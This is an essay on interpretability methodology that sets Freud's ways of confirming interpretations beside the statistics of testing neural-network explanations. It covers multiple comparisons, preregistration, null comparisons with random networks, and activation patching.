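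Freud admits that a "no" seldom makes him give up a construction. But he doesn't trust a "yes" either, since a patient may agree in order to keep something else hidden. He counts a "yes" only if the patient then produces new memories that extend the construction. He occasionally accepts a "no" as a fair objection, but more often takes it as a sign of resistance or of an incomplete construction. He says a "no" is compatible with a correct construction but isn't evidence for one. So each answer by itself is about as likely if the construction is wrong as if it is right (a likelihood ratio close to 1). This is a good reply to the charge as the scientist put it, because the analyst no longer counts both answers as support for the construction.

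Freud looks for indirect confirmation instead. The patient may say "I've never thought of that", offer an association that resembles the construction, or make a revealing slip. When Freud suggested to one patient that he found a fee too high, the man meant to reply that ten dollars meant nothing to him but said "ten shillings". If a construction is wrong, Freud says, the patient seems untouched by it, and the analyst should eventually admit the mistake. Freud calls each construction a conjecture that only the later course of the analysis can settle.

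An analyst who relies on indirect signs instead of the patient's answers can still adjust how he reads those signs. Freud doesn't say how closely the patient's later associations must resemble the construction or how soon they must appear, and he allows that a patient who shows no reaction may react later. In patients with a strong sense of guilt or a need to suffer, he takes worsening symptoms as a sign that the construction was right, although elsewhere he counts recovery in favour of his interpretations. These claims are consistent if the analyst identifies such patients beforehand, but if he identifies them because they got worse, he can count both recovery and worsening in his favour.

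Reaction formation raises the same difficulty. In this defence, someone hides an unacceptable feeling by displaying its opposite. A man who hates his father, for example, may be unusually kind to him. People probably do this sometimes, but an analyst who has already decided that the man is hostile can count both rudeness and kindness as evidence. To test the idea, the analyst would have to say in advance how this kindness differs from ordinary kindness, for example that it is rigid and disappears when the man is drunk.

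### The Chicago analysts

A group of Chicago analysts spent three years trying to agree on their interpretations and repeatedly ran into this problem. Philip Seitz, who coordinated the project, described it in a chapter of *Methods of Research in Psychotherapy* (Gottschalk and Auerbach, eds., 1966). The group began with six analysts and had eight members in all. Each received the same notes on a patient's session and separately wrote down what had upset the patient, which conflict was uppermost in his mind, how he was defending himself against it, and the evidence for and against this interpretation. They then read one another's versions without names attached, revised their own, and met to compare them.

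The study was carefully designed, and Seitz called the results "strongly negative". In one session, a patient gave a filmed interview to a female consultant, and his analyst, Al, unexpectedly left. All five interpreters agreed Al's absence mattered. Three thought the patient's underlying trouble was hostile rivalry with Al, one a wish to please the consultant, and one passive homosexual feelings towards Al. The group discussed this session in eight two-hour meetings and, if anything, found more points of disagreement.

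Seitz asks whether a patient's passivity is a defence against his competitiveness or the other way round, and concedes that analysts couldn't yet tell reliably. Evidence for either reading could therefore be explained by the other. Seitz's group also found it easier to agree about whole interviews than about a single dream. Interpretations of longer material were more abstract, which made it easier to fit several of them into one general scheme. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from making the interpretations less specific.

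Seitz thought that the analysts had relied too much on intuition, and that each was probably partly right, because several motives can produce the same behaviour. The second claim is plausible, but it would fit almost any pattern of disagreement unless someone could say which part each analyst had got right. Seitz's own interpretation of the filmed session is a better example, because it ends with a list of what doesn't fit. The patient had talked about being asked to make peace between a woman and the head of an organisation. A man intent on beating a rival for a woman's favour should have disliked that job, and Seitz recognised that his interpretation didn't explain this detail well.

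### One neuron and three collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer and found different patterns in different collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked what various songs meant. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and reported historical events. In novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have been confident in a label that didn't fit the others.

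Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or were random. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets, so the annotators weren't just imagining patterns. But when the researchers ranked sentences by a random direction in the model's activations, both annotators found a pattern 82% of the time. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of sentences.

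This happens mostly because BERT puts similar sentences close together and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and so have something in common, whether or not the direction means anything.

The loose definition of a "pattern" made this worse, because any property that the sentences shared could count, from their topic to their length. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions and another found 40 in 25, though the annotators hadn't all judged the same directions. Some meanings did hold across all four collections. For about 2% of the pairs of neurons and words that the researchers checked, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, along the neuron's direction in every collection, which is far more than chance would produce. The problem of choosing one body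 of text still applies today, but the percentages may not apply to modern features, because BERT is an old, small model and these were activations for whole sentences.

### How often a lucky result turns up

Suppose a researcher tests whether a feature has anything to do with deception, using the common 5% threshold. If there is no connection, the test will still report one 5% of the time. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one false hit is

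1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. It makes no difference if the researcher stops at the first hit and never runs the remaining tests. The standard correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tries. At 0.5% per try, the overall chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5% again. If the tries overlap, as different analyses of the same data do, the chance of a false hit is usually below 40% but still above 5%.

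The same arithmetic applies to Freud's indirect confirmations. If an analyst accepts any of ten independent signs as confirmation, and each has a 5% chance of appearing after a wrong construction, the analyst will "confirm" about 40% of wrong constructions. A researcher who screens 10,000 irrelevant features of a neural network at the 5% threshold should expect about 500 false hits. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, lists methods for correcting such screens among the contributions statisticians could make to interpretability.

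The explanation researchers reach can also depend on their choice of method. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for the circuit behind the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, a much-studied early language model. The study varied seven choices, such as how to blank out a part and how to score the result, and every option came from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the work happened in early, middle or late layers and how many parts it involved. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement put the work in the early layers, and the next most common put it in the late layers.

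Some of the disagreement concerned only the size of the circuit, which depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27% of the pairs still disagreed. An analyst who preferred one answer could have reached it without doing anything improper. The study covered one small model and one task, and the procedure discarded about half the combinations because they didn't produce a usable circuit, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

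Even a researcher who never changes the method has to choose examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples and searched for the circuit again in each. They also varied the wording of the prompts and the settings of the method. Small changes often led to very different circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely repeat their analysis on resampled data and report how much the circuit changes.

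### When a rescue is legitimate

A failed prediction alone isn't enough to tell which assumption is wrong. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, and found Neptune where they had calculated it would be. They later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory turned out to explain the orbit. Both proposals were legitimate ways to defend Newton's theory because each made a further prediction that could fail.

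The same rule applies to neural networks. Suppose researchers remove a part they think is responsible for some behaviour, and nothing changes, as happened with the sentiment neuron. The common defences of their explanation can each be turned into a test.

| Rescue | What it should predict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A backup part took over. | Removing the original part and a named backup does much more harm than removing the original and a random part. | Removing both does little harm. |
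| The concept is spread over many parts. | Removing a few directions, found on one set of texts, stops the behaviour on another set and leaves other abilities intact. | The behaviour stops only when the model fails at everything. |
| The feature has several meanings. | The listed meanings predict what activates it in a new kind of text. | Each new kind of text requires another meaning. |

Someone could say that neuron 221 stands for songs, dates and taking things out of pockets. This explanation fits the three collections because it was made to fit them. One could test it by writing down the three meanings and then checking them against other material, such as medical records or recipes.

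A failed prediction should lower researchers' confidence in an explanation even if an untested assumption could account for the failure. Suppose researchers are 50% sure that an attention head is responsible for a behaviour, and think there is a 10% chance that it has a backup if it is. Suppose also that removing the head does visible damage 95% of the time if it is responsible and has no backup, never if it is responsible and has one, and 10% of the time if it isn't responsible. If they remove the head and see no damage, their confidence should fall from 50% to about 14%. They can fairly say that if the head is responsible, it probably has a backup, but they can't use that possibility to justify staying 50% sure.

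Now they remove the suspected backup as well. Suppose this has a 90% chance of causing damage if there is a backup and a 10% chance if there isn't. Damage would then raise their confidence back to about 51%, and no damage would lower it to 6%. These figures are invented, but in general a further test can restore the confidence lost after the failure, which the excuse alone can't do.

Freud's claim that a patient's "no" points to an incomplete construction could satisfy this rule. It implies that once the analyst supplies the missing part, the patient will agree and produce new memories. But Freud sets no limit on how long this may take, and the longer it takes, the more chances the analyst has to influence what the patient remembers.

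### Making the choices in advance

Researchers can limit this flexibility by making their choices before they see the results. Psychologists adopted this practice after many of their published findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to it as a precedent for interpretability. A preregistration is a dated document that states the hypothesis, the data, the analysis and the result that would count as failure. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers fix the model version, its settings and the exact prompts, disclose any pilot tests, and separate planned tests from things they noticed along the way. Interpretability researchers testing a claim about a feature would also need to fix the wording of its label and how strong an activation must be to count.

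Mahale preregistered the GPT-2 study and drafted two abstracts beforehand, one for each outcome. One preregistered hypothesis was that statements based on real circuits would be no more or less consistent than statements based on random ones. It failed in a surprising direction, with 73% disagreement for the real circuits and 68% for the random ones. Mahale then found that the difference came from the mixture of circuit sizes. At equal sizes the real circuits did better, with 27% disagreement against 42%. The planned comparison was misleading, and an additional analysis corrected it. Preregistration allows such analyses and lets readers see which ones were added later.

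An easier safeguard is to test a label on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in writing it. But this test can miss a mistake if the held-out examples come from the same source as the original ones. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had set aside half of the Quora questions, the second half would probably have confirmed that neuron 221 was about songs. The held-out texts need to differ from the original ones in whatever respect is supposed to make no difference to the label.

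Having several analysts work separately can reveal flexibility that one analyst wouldn't notice. Mahale mentions an accidental version of the Chicago experiment, in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same network behaviour and a third found both partly right. A deliberate version would give several teams the same network and question, and have each submit an answer before seeing the others'. The answers should be predictions about particular inputs or interventions, since the Chicago analysts found that abstract formulations can easily be made to agree.

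Asking people to rate a finished explanation is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people rated explanations of a network for qualities such as correctness and faithfulness. Their ratings were within one point of each other 78% of the time, but their agreement averaged only 0.02 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to systematic differences between raters with different levels of expertise. If that is right, an explanation's score depends a good deal on who rates it.

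### Four thresholds and what became of them

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows both why fixed thresholds are useful and how much they leave undecided. McCann trained a very small network, similar in design to a language model and with about 104,000 weights, on sequences of brackets. At each position, the network had to output the type of bracket, how deeply the brackets were nested, and whether the sequence was still valid. McCann assigned roles to the network's parts, such as a head that counts depth, and set four numerical thresholds that an explanation of the network had to meet.

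| What the explanation must match | Threshold | Original network | Four retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (difference) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | three passed, one reached 0.00019 |
| Weights (squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Effects of replacing a part's activations (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Effects of removing a part (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

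The original network had three passes and a near miss, and McCann says the three passes mean nothing. The plan was to write the explanation as a separate program and compile it into a network, but the compiler wasn't available. McCann instead used an annotated copy of the trained network, whose weights therefore matched. The planned formula for predicting the effects of changing a part did badly, with a correlation of −0.22, so McCann replaced it with one that equals the measured effect by mathematical identity, apart from rounding. The only real test left was of the output probabilities, and it compared the network with the correct answers, so it mainly showed that the network does the task well.

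So the thresholds stayed the same while the things being compared changed. The paper calls a change to the training method the project's only deviation from its original plan, but it also reports replacing the program and the formula and using a tenth of the planned samples. All of these changes had practical reasons. Preregistering the procedures as well as the thresholds would have made it easier to see that passing no longer tested the original claim.

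The thresholds were more useful when McCann tested the explanation on four networks retrained from different starting points. Their behaviour nearly always matched, but the weights and the predicted effects clearly didn't. In this test, the last two rows of the table are a single measurement. Under a vaguer standard, a correlation of 0.6 might have counted as agreement.

McCann then tried to save the explanation by proposing that the networks compute the same thing but training has randomly rotated their internal coordinates. This proposal also predicted that a sparse autoencoder trained on one network would fail on another but work once the rotation was undone. Before the correction, the autoencoder did worse than a constant guess. After it, the autoencoder recovered 98% to 99% of the variation in the activations. The results were similar, though less uniform, in nine larger networks trained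 on ordinary text.

The rescue therefore satisfies the rule, but the test was easier to pass than it looks. The same autoencoder recovered 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise that had the same average and overall pattern of variation as real activations. A rotation that merely lined up these patterns might have done nearly as well, even if the networks had few features in common. A more demanding test is whether each feature becomes active on the same inputs in both networks. In the bracket networks, the correction raised the correlation between a feature's activations in the two networks from between 0.03 and 0.51 to between 0.27 and 0.74. In the larger networks, the correlation reached only 0.25 to 0.44. The rescue explains only part of the failure, because the weights still missed their threshold by a factor of more than 200 after McCann searched for the best rotation.

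## Comparison with systems that contain nothing to find

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer describes giving the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about hobbies, reading and ambitions, and promising each of them a personality sketch based on the answers. A week later he gave them all the same sketch, each copy labeled with a student's name. He had taken most of its 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. Before learning that the sketches were identical, the students rated how well they revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The ratings averaged 4.26.

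All but one of the students marked "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true, and it probably was. Their mistake was crediting the questionnaire. A statement that fits nearly everyone will fit a particular student whether or not the questionnaire measured anything, so the student's agreement is almost no evidence that it did (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4.

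Forer had no comparison group that received genuine sketches, so he couldn't say whether those would have scored higher. But he did find that a sketch can score 4.3 even when its author has ignored the answers, so a 4.3 is not by itself evidence that a sketch is based on them.

### What a null comparison measures

In a null comparison, researchers run the same method on a system known to lack the mechanism in question and see what it finds. McCann did this with an autoencoder, which scored nearly as well on random noise as on a real network.

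The comparison estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting the result if the hypothesis is false. If a method gives a positive result for nearly every network that lacks a mechanism, another positive result is very little evidence that the mechanism is present, however plausible the explanation looks.

Analysts can't make this comparison properly, because every patient has had a childhood. They could approximate it by pairing one patient's dream with another patient's associations, giving both to an analyst who doesn't know about the switch, and counting how often the analyst finds a hidden thought connecting the two. If mismatched pairs yielded convincing interpretations as often as real ones, Freud's success in linking the theatre tickets to his patient's marriage would be very weak evidence for his interpretation. The comparison is much easier with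 a neural network, because researchers can make as many empty systems as they like by replacing its weights with random numbers.

In the best-known null comparison, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They divided the search area into 8,064 small cubes and tested whether the signal in each one changed when a photograph appeared. Sixteen cubes passed at the 0.1% significance threshold, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

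At that threshold, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false hits. The analysis also blurred neighbouring cubes together, which makes false hits clump and look like active regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no hits remained. All the major software included this standard correction, but many scientists didn't use it. In the fuller paper they published later, Bennett and colleagues found that 60% to 75% of the relevant 2008 studies in each of five journals had corrected their results. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had.

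Finding apparent brain activity in one dead salmon shows that an fMRI analysis can produce false positives, but not how often it does. Estimating that rate would require scanning many subjects known to have no brain activity.

### Heat maps that survive random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested the heat maps that were then the usual way to explain image classifiers, much as the dead-salmon study had tested brain imaging. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The simplest kind of heat map shows how sensitive the output is to each input, which here is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so new weights produce a new map. If a method produces the same map after the weights have been scrambled, the map can't be showing what the network learned.

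Researchers scrambled a network's weights all at once, then one layer after another, then in single layers with the rest intact, to see whether its attribution maps changed. They also compared the maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels, in which "dog" might be attached to a picture of a bus. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that the maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data, although both methods had done well on other measures.

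*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives an example from another method, in which the heat map for a photograph of a bird still shows the bird after several blocks of the network have been randomised. The bird remains visible because its outline comes from the photograph. An edge detector, which cannot identify birds, would also draw a recognisable one.

But a method can fail such a test for reasons that have little to do with the method. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a good map and a useless one will both mark the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps then highlighted the object each network was trained to name, and they looked different from a random network's maps.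 Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The original failures therefore depended partly on the pictures. A comparison with a system that contains nothing to find is informative only if a correct explanation would look different from the one that system produces.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and made several random versions of each. In one, they replaced every weight with noise of the same average size and spread. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. They also used the models as they were before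 training. As a control, they fed the trained network fresh noise for every token, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

They trained autoencoders on all of these and sampled 100 features from each. A language model labelled each feature, and they scored the label by how well it predicted which words activate the feature. Labels for features from the random networks did about as well as those from the trained networks, and both did far better than those from the control. The trained and random networks were also much closer to each other than to the control on the usual technical scores, such as how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations.

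It would be easy to conclude that the features are imaginary, but the random networks' features respond to something real. In one of them, a feature in layer 20 is active on the letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The network has learned nothing, but "Stark" enters it as a particular list of numbers and comes out of each random layer as another particular list. Heap and colleagues show why in the simplest case. If an activation is a sum of a few directions,

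x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

then multiplying it by any matrix of weights W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

Multiplying by a matrix changes the features' directions but not their coefficients, so the number of active features stays small. Real layers also apply other operations, and experiments with small random networks suggest that these may even make activations sparser.

"Active on the word *Stark*" would therefore be a simple and true description of that feature. It just wouldn't be a discovery about anything the network had learned. (The label the model actually wrote was about people or entities with authority over something, so an interpreter can also go wrong about a feature this simple.)

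Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores had hidden when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In random networks, most features were tied to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, and some were active on many different words that fitted a single label. One responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic growth. In the random networks, features that covered more words tended to get worse labels. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score isn't evidence that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks. Their experiments cover one family of models and one collection of text, though the arithmetic above would apply to others.

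### Random parts in the autoencoder

Another control randomises part of the autoencoder and leaves the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using two trained models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In a second, the encoder stayed at its random starting values. In a third, each decoder direction could change but had to stay close to its random starting value.

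In the main comparison, the random baselines scored about as well as the trained versions, which should concern anyone who relies on the standard measures. The baselines scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained versions, on how well labels predicted activations. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact about a city without changing others.

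On some measures, though, only the third version, which stayed near its random start, came close to full training. It recovered 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for one type of fully trained autoencoder. The version with a fixed decoder recovered 58%, and the one with a fixed encoder recovered 60%. On editing, the version with a fixed decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

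The third version is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. A direction d at that limit can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is a direction at right angles to it that training is free to choose. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A learned component of 0.6 is roughly thirty times that. So this autoencoder could learn a great deal while staying "near random", and its good scores don't show that random directions are enough.

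The result for detecting concepts is harder to explain away because, at one setting, the version with a completely fixed decoder and the trained version both scored 0.70. The fixed version's encoder could still learn when to use each direction, though. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. Some voxels in the salmon scan appeared active for the same reason.

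Korznikov and colleagues also ran the opposite check, using artificial data with known features. They built activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder recovered about 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth found 43%. A null comparison can't reveal this failure because it detects false positives, not missed features. They describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, and don't think the results rule out the method.

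### A test with twenty random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns these comparisons into a general statistical test. It uses the term "dead salmon" only for cases where a complete analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation.

In the paper's own example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with entirely random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main patterns of variation in each layer, and checked whether any correlated with how positive the review was. Several did at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. But they also trained a simple probe on each layer, and it distinguished positive from negative reviews more accurately than chance. That result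 would survive a correction because it reflects a real difference between the sentences. Even after random layers, a sentence containing "terrible" has a different average activation from one containing "wonderful", and the probe learns to use the difference.

So chance is the wrong thing to compare the probe with. The paper's Appendix A compares it with the same probe on random networks. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from one layer of a trained network with 82% accuracy. The researchers make B random copies of the network, train a new probe on each, and count the number k that do at least as well. Then

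p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks reaches 82%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. If one of them does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the threshold. The formula adds 1 because the trained network is one of the 21. If training made no difference, all 21 would be interchangeable, and each would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. The smallest possible p is therefore 1/21 with 20 random networks, and about 0.0099 with 100.

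Twenty random networks are therefore enough to test one claim about one layer chosen beforehand. Someone who tests all 12 layers of BERT and divides the threshold by 12 would need at least 239 to have any chance of passing. A researcher can use fewer by treating the search as part of the method and comparing the best layer from the trained network with the best layer from each random one.

The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference. If the random networks all scored 70% and the trained one 71%, p would still be 0.048.

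Appendix A reports three real tests, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers trended toward a difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The third test was whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places. A probe on the embeddings of place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers on top of those embeddings reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the gap was well beyond what chance would produce.

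In that third test, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The 45% therefore still reflects what the model learned, and only the gap between it and the fully trained model's result measures what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested the whole model.

### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several weaker nulls, which destroy less of the network than full randomisation does. They suit different questions.

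| What the researchers change | What the comparison can help settle |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Whether the result depends on training at all |
| The layers, but not the embeddings | Whether the structure was already in the embeddings |
| One block of layers | Whether that block contributes |
| The axes of the activations, by a random rotation | Whether individual neurons matter, or only directions |
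| The labels given to a probe | Whether the probe would do as well with meaningless labels |
| Nothing, but the network comes from partway through training | Whether the structure appears early or late |

A poorly chosen comparison can make the test uninformative. Rotating the activations usually doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can be rotated to match. Rotation would therefore be a useless null for the sentiment result, though a sensible one for a claim about neuron 221. The choice of comparison can also change the conclusion. The BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied stood out when compared with random sentences, but not when compared with random directions.

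Computing time is a poor reason to skip the comparison when the method needs little of it. Random rotations, shuffled labels and a single randomised block take one run of the network or less, with no need to retrain it. Autoencoders take longer, because each random network needs a new one. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip to train each of theirs, so a test with 20 random networks would take ten days on that chip. That is practical for a model of this size, but probably not for a very large one, where a researcher might have to use only two or three random networks and report the scores without a p-value.

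### What beating a random network leaves open

A network with random weights is an easy null to beat, because nearly anything a trained network has learned will distinguish the two. Suppose a probe for "the model recognises that it is being tested" scores 90% on a trained model and at most 70% on 20 random ones. The probe beats the null, but it could also do so by detecting formal prose, which trained models surely represent better than random ones do. To rule that out, the researcher needs a null that has learned about formal prose but not about evaluations, such as a model trained on the same text with every mention of evaluations removed.

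Failing to beat the null can also mislead, by suggesting that a network lacks information it has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that BERT's other layers contain no information about parts of speech. They do, but much of it comes in with the words and survives the random layers too, so the comparison shows only how much the trained layers add. The architecture contributes as well. A network built to compare neighbouring pixels will respond to edges before any training, so a heat map that shows edges may accurately show what the network does.

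Some methods fail even this weak test. For example, certain ways of matching a network to a proposed algorithm can succeed on random networks. When a method passes, the p-value applies only to the score, not to the explanation attached to it. If Forer had used the students' answers to write a different sketch for each of the 39, and each student had reliably picked out their own, he would have shown that the questionnaire measured something about them. But a sketch that traced a student's insecurity to a strict father could have passed that test because the student was insecure, even if the father wasn't strict.

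## What causal intervention does and does not show

A student can be insecure and have a strict father without the father being the cause. Testing whether strict fathers cause insecurity would require comparing people who had one with similar people who didn't. Grünbaum thought psychoanalysis lacked such comparisons, and analysts can hardly make them in the consulting room, where they see only people who come for treatment. Finding the same repressed wish in most of those patients would be little evidence that it causes neurosis, unless the wish is rarer in people without a neurosis. Similarly, coffee drinkers' recoveries from colds are little evidence that coffee cures colds unless people who don't drink it recover less often.

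Grünbaum stated his rule for causal claims in a 1994 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. To show that a factor is causally relevant to an outcome in some group, one needs evidence that the outcome is more or less common among members with the factor than among those without it. He wanted this evidence to come from surveys and experiments outside the consulting room. He also cited findings that he thought already refuted Freud's theory of paranoia, such as the existence of openly gay people who are paranoid.

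The philosopher Thomas Nagel (not the Ernest Nagel who criticised Freud's vagueness in 1959) also found that theory implausible, but didn't think Freud's achievement depended on it. He agreed that psychoanalytic explanations are causal and need evidence, but thought everyday life already supplies much of that evidence. We constantly explain what people do by their beliefs and wishes, and in countless simple cases prediction and control confirm the explanations. These explanations work, Nagel wrote, "because that's the kind of system a human being is", and Freud extended this method to wishes people don't know they have. Nagel was partly following Richard Wollheim, who had asked how anyone tests common-sense psychology. Grünbaum answered that his rule covers common-sense psychology too, since insults cause anger only if people are angry more often when someone has insulted them than when they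 haven't been insulted.

Nagel's example was an elderly man who reputedly fell asleep whenever the stock market report came on the radio. A psychiatrist proposed that this expressed difficult feelings about his father, and the man remembered his father telling him, over fifty years earlier, to listen to such reports. Nagel found the interpretation convincing because the man's life as a private scholar already pointed to mixed feelings about his inherited wealth. Grünbaum suspected boredom, and asked whether the man stayed awake once he had remembered. Nagel replied that if the man had stayed awake, Grünbaum would have attributed the change to suggestion. Neither proposed playing the man other broadcasts that were equally dull, which would at least have tested the boredom explanation.

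Nagel is right that people reasonably accept many everyday explanations without a survey. But as Grünbaum pointed out, rival schools of analysts interpret the same patients in incompatible ways, and we can't use intuition to choose between their interpretations.

Wollheim also complained that Grünbaum had neglected the intermediate steps by which a repressed wish supposedly becomes a delusion. Grünbaum replied that he had described those steps and that nobody had evidence for them. Such evidence matters because a difference in frequency can show that a cause has an effect without showing how. The psychologist Howard Shevrin described an attempt to study such steps more directly. He showed patients words that analysts had linked to the unconscious causes of their phobias, and the patients' brain responses grouped the words correctly only when the words appeared too briefly to notice. This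 is evidence that the patients' brains connected the words, but not that an unconscious conflict produced the phobias.

Neural network researchers can't use Nagel's argument, because nobody has a lifetime of everyday experience in dealing successfully with attention heads. But they can change any intermediate step in a network's computation and see what happens.

### Four kinds of intervention

In ablation, researchers remove a part's contribution and measure how the output changes. The simplest version sets the part's activation to zero. Zero may be an unusual value for that part, so researchers often substitute its average over many texts (mean ablation) or its value on another text (resample ablation). Ablation tests the claim that the network needs the part for a task. If the network does just as well without it, that claim is false.

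Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate activation patching with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the part's activation.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it normally completes with "Rome", but insert the saved activation.
3. See whether the answer moves towards "Paris".

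Researchers usually measure the movement in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Here the measure could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run), −1 on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run), and 2 on the Colosseum prompt after patching. Then

recovery = (2 − (−1)) ÷ (3 − (−1)) = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

Patching a part's activity from the clean run into the corrupted one tests the claim that the part carries enough information to restore the clean answer. A recovery near zero would refute that claim. A recovery of 75% doesn't mean that the part accounts for three quarters of the effect, because another part might also restore 75% by itself. To test whether the part's information is necessary, researchers patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the score stays at its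 clean value of 3, the network can produce the clean answer without that information.

"Interchange intervention" is often another name for activation patching, but some researchers use it for a more demanding test. They write down a small algorithm, say which activation stands for each of its variables, and check whether a swap changes the network's answer as it would change the algorithm's. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the algorithm might record whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name. Here the repeated name came second, so the output is "Mary". Researchers then replace the activation that is supposed to stand for "second" with one from a sentence where the repeated name came first. This swap would make the algorithm output "John", the wrong answer, and the network should do the same. The share of swaps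 on which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. A low share refutes the proposed match between algorithm and activations, while a share of 100% supports it only for the swaps that researchers tried.

Causal scrubbing tests whether an explanation has left anything out. Researchers replace activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs, wherever the explanation implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. For example, if a head supposedly carries only the position of the repeated name, its activation can come from any sentence with the repeated name in that position, even if the names are different. A large fall in performance refutes the explanation. But an explanation in which everything matters will pass, because it allows no replacements. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024),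 the full test is also often impractical because it treats every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### A circuit for choosing "Mary"

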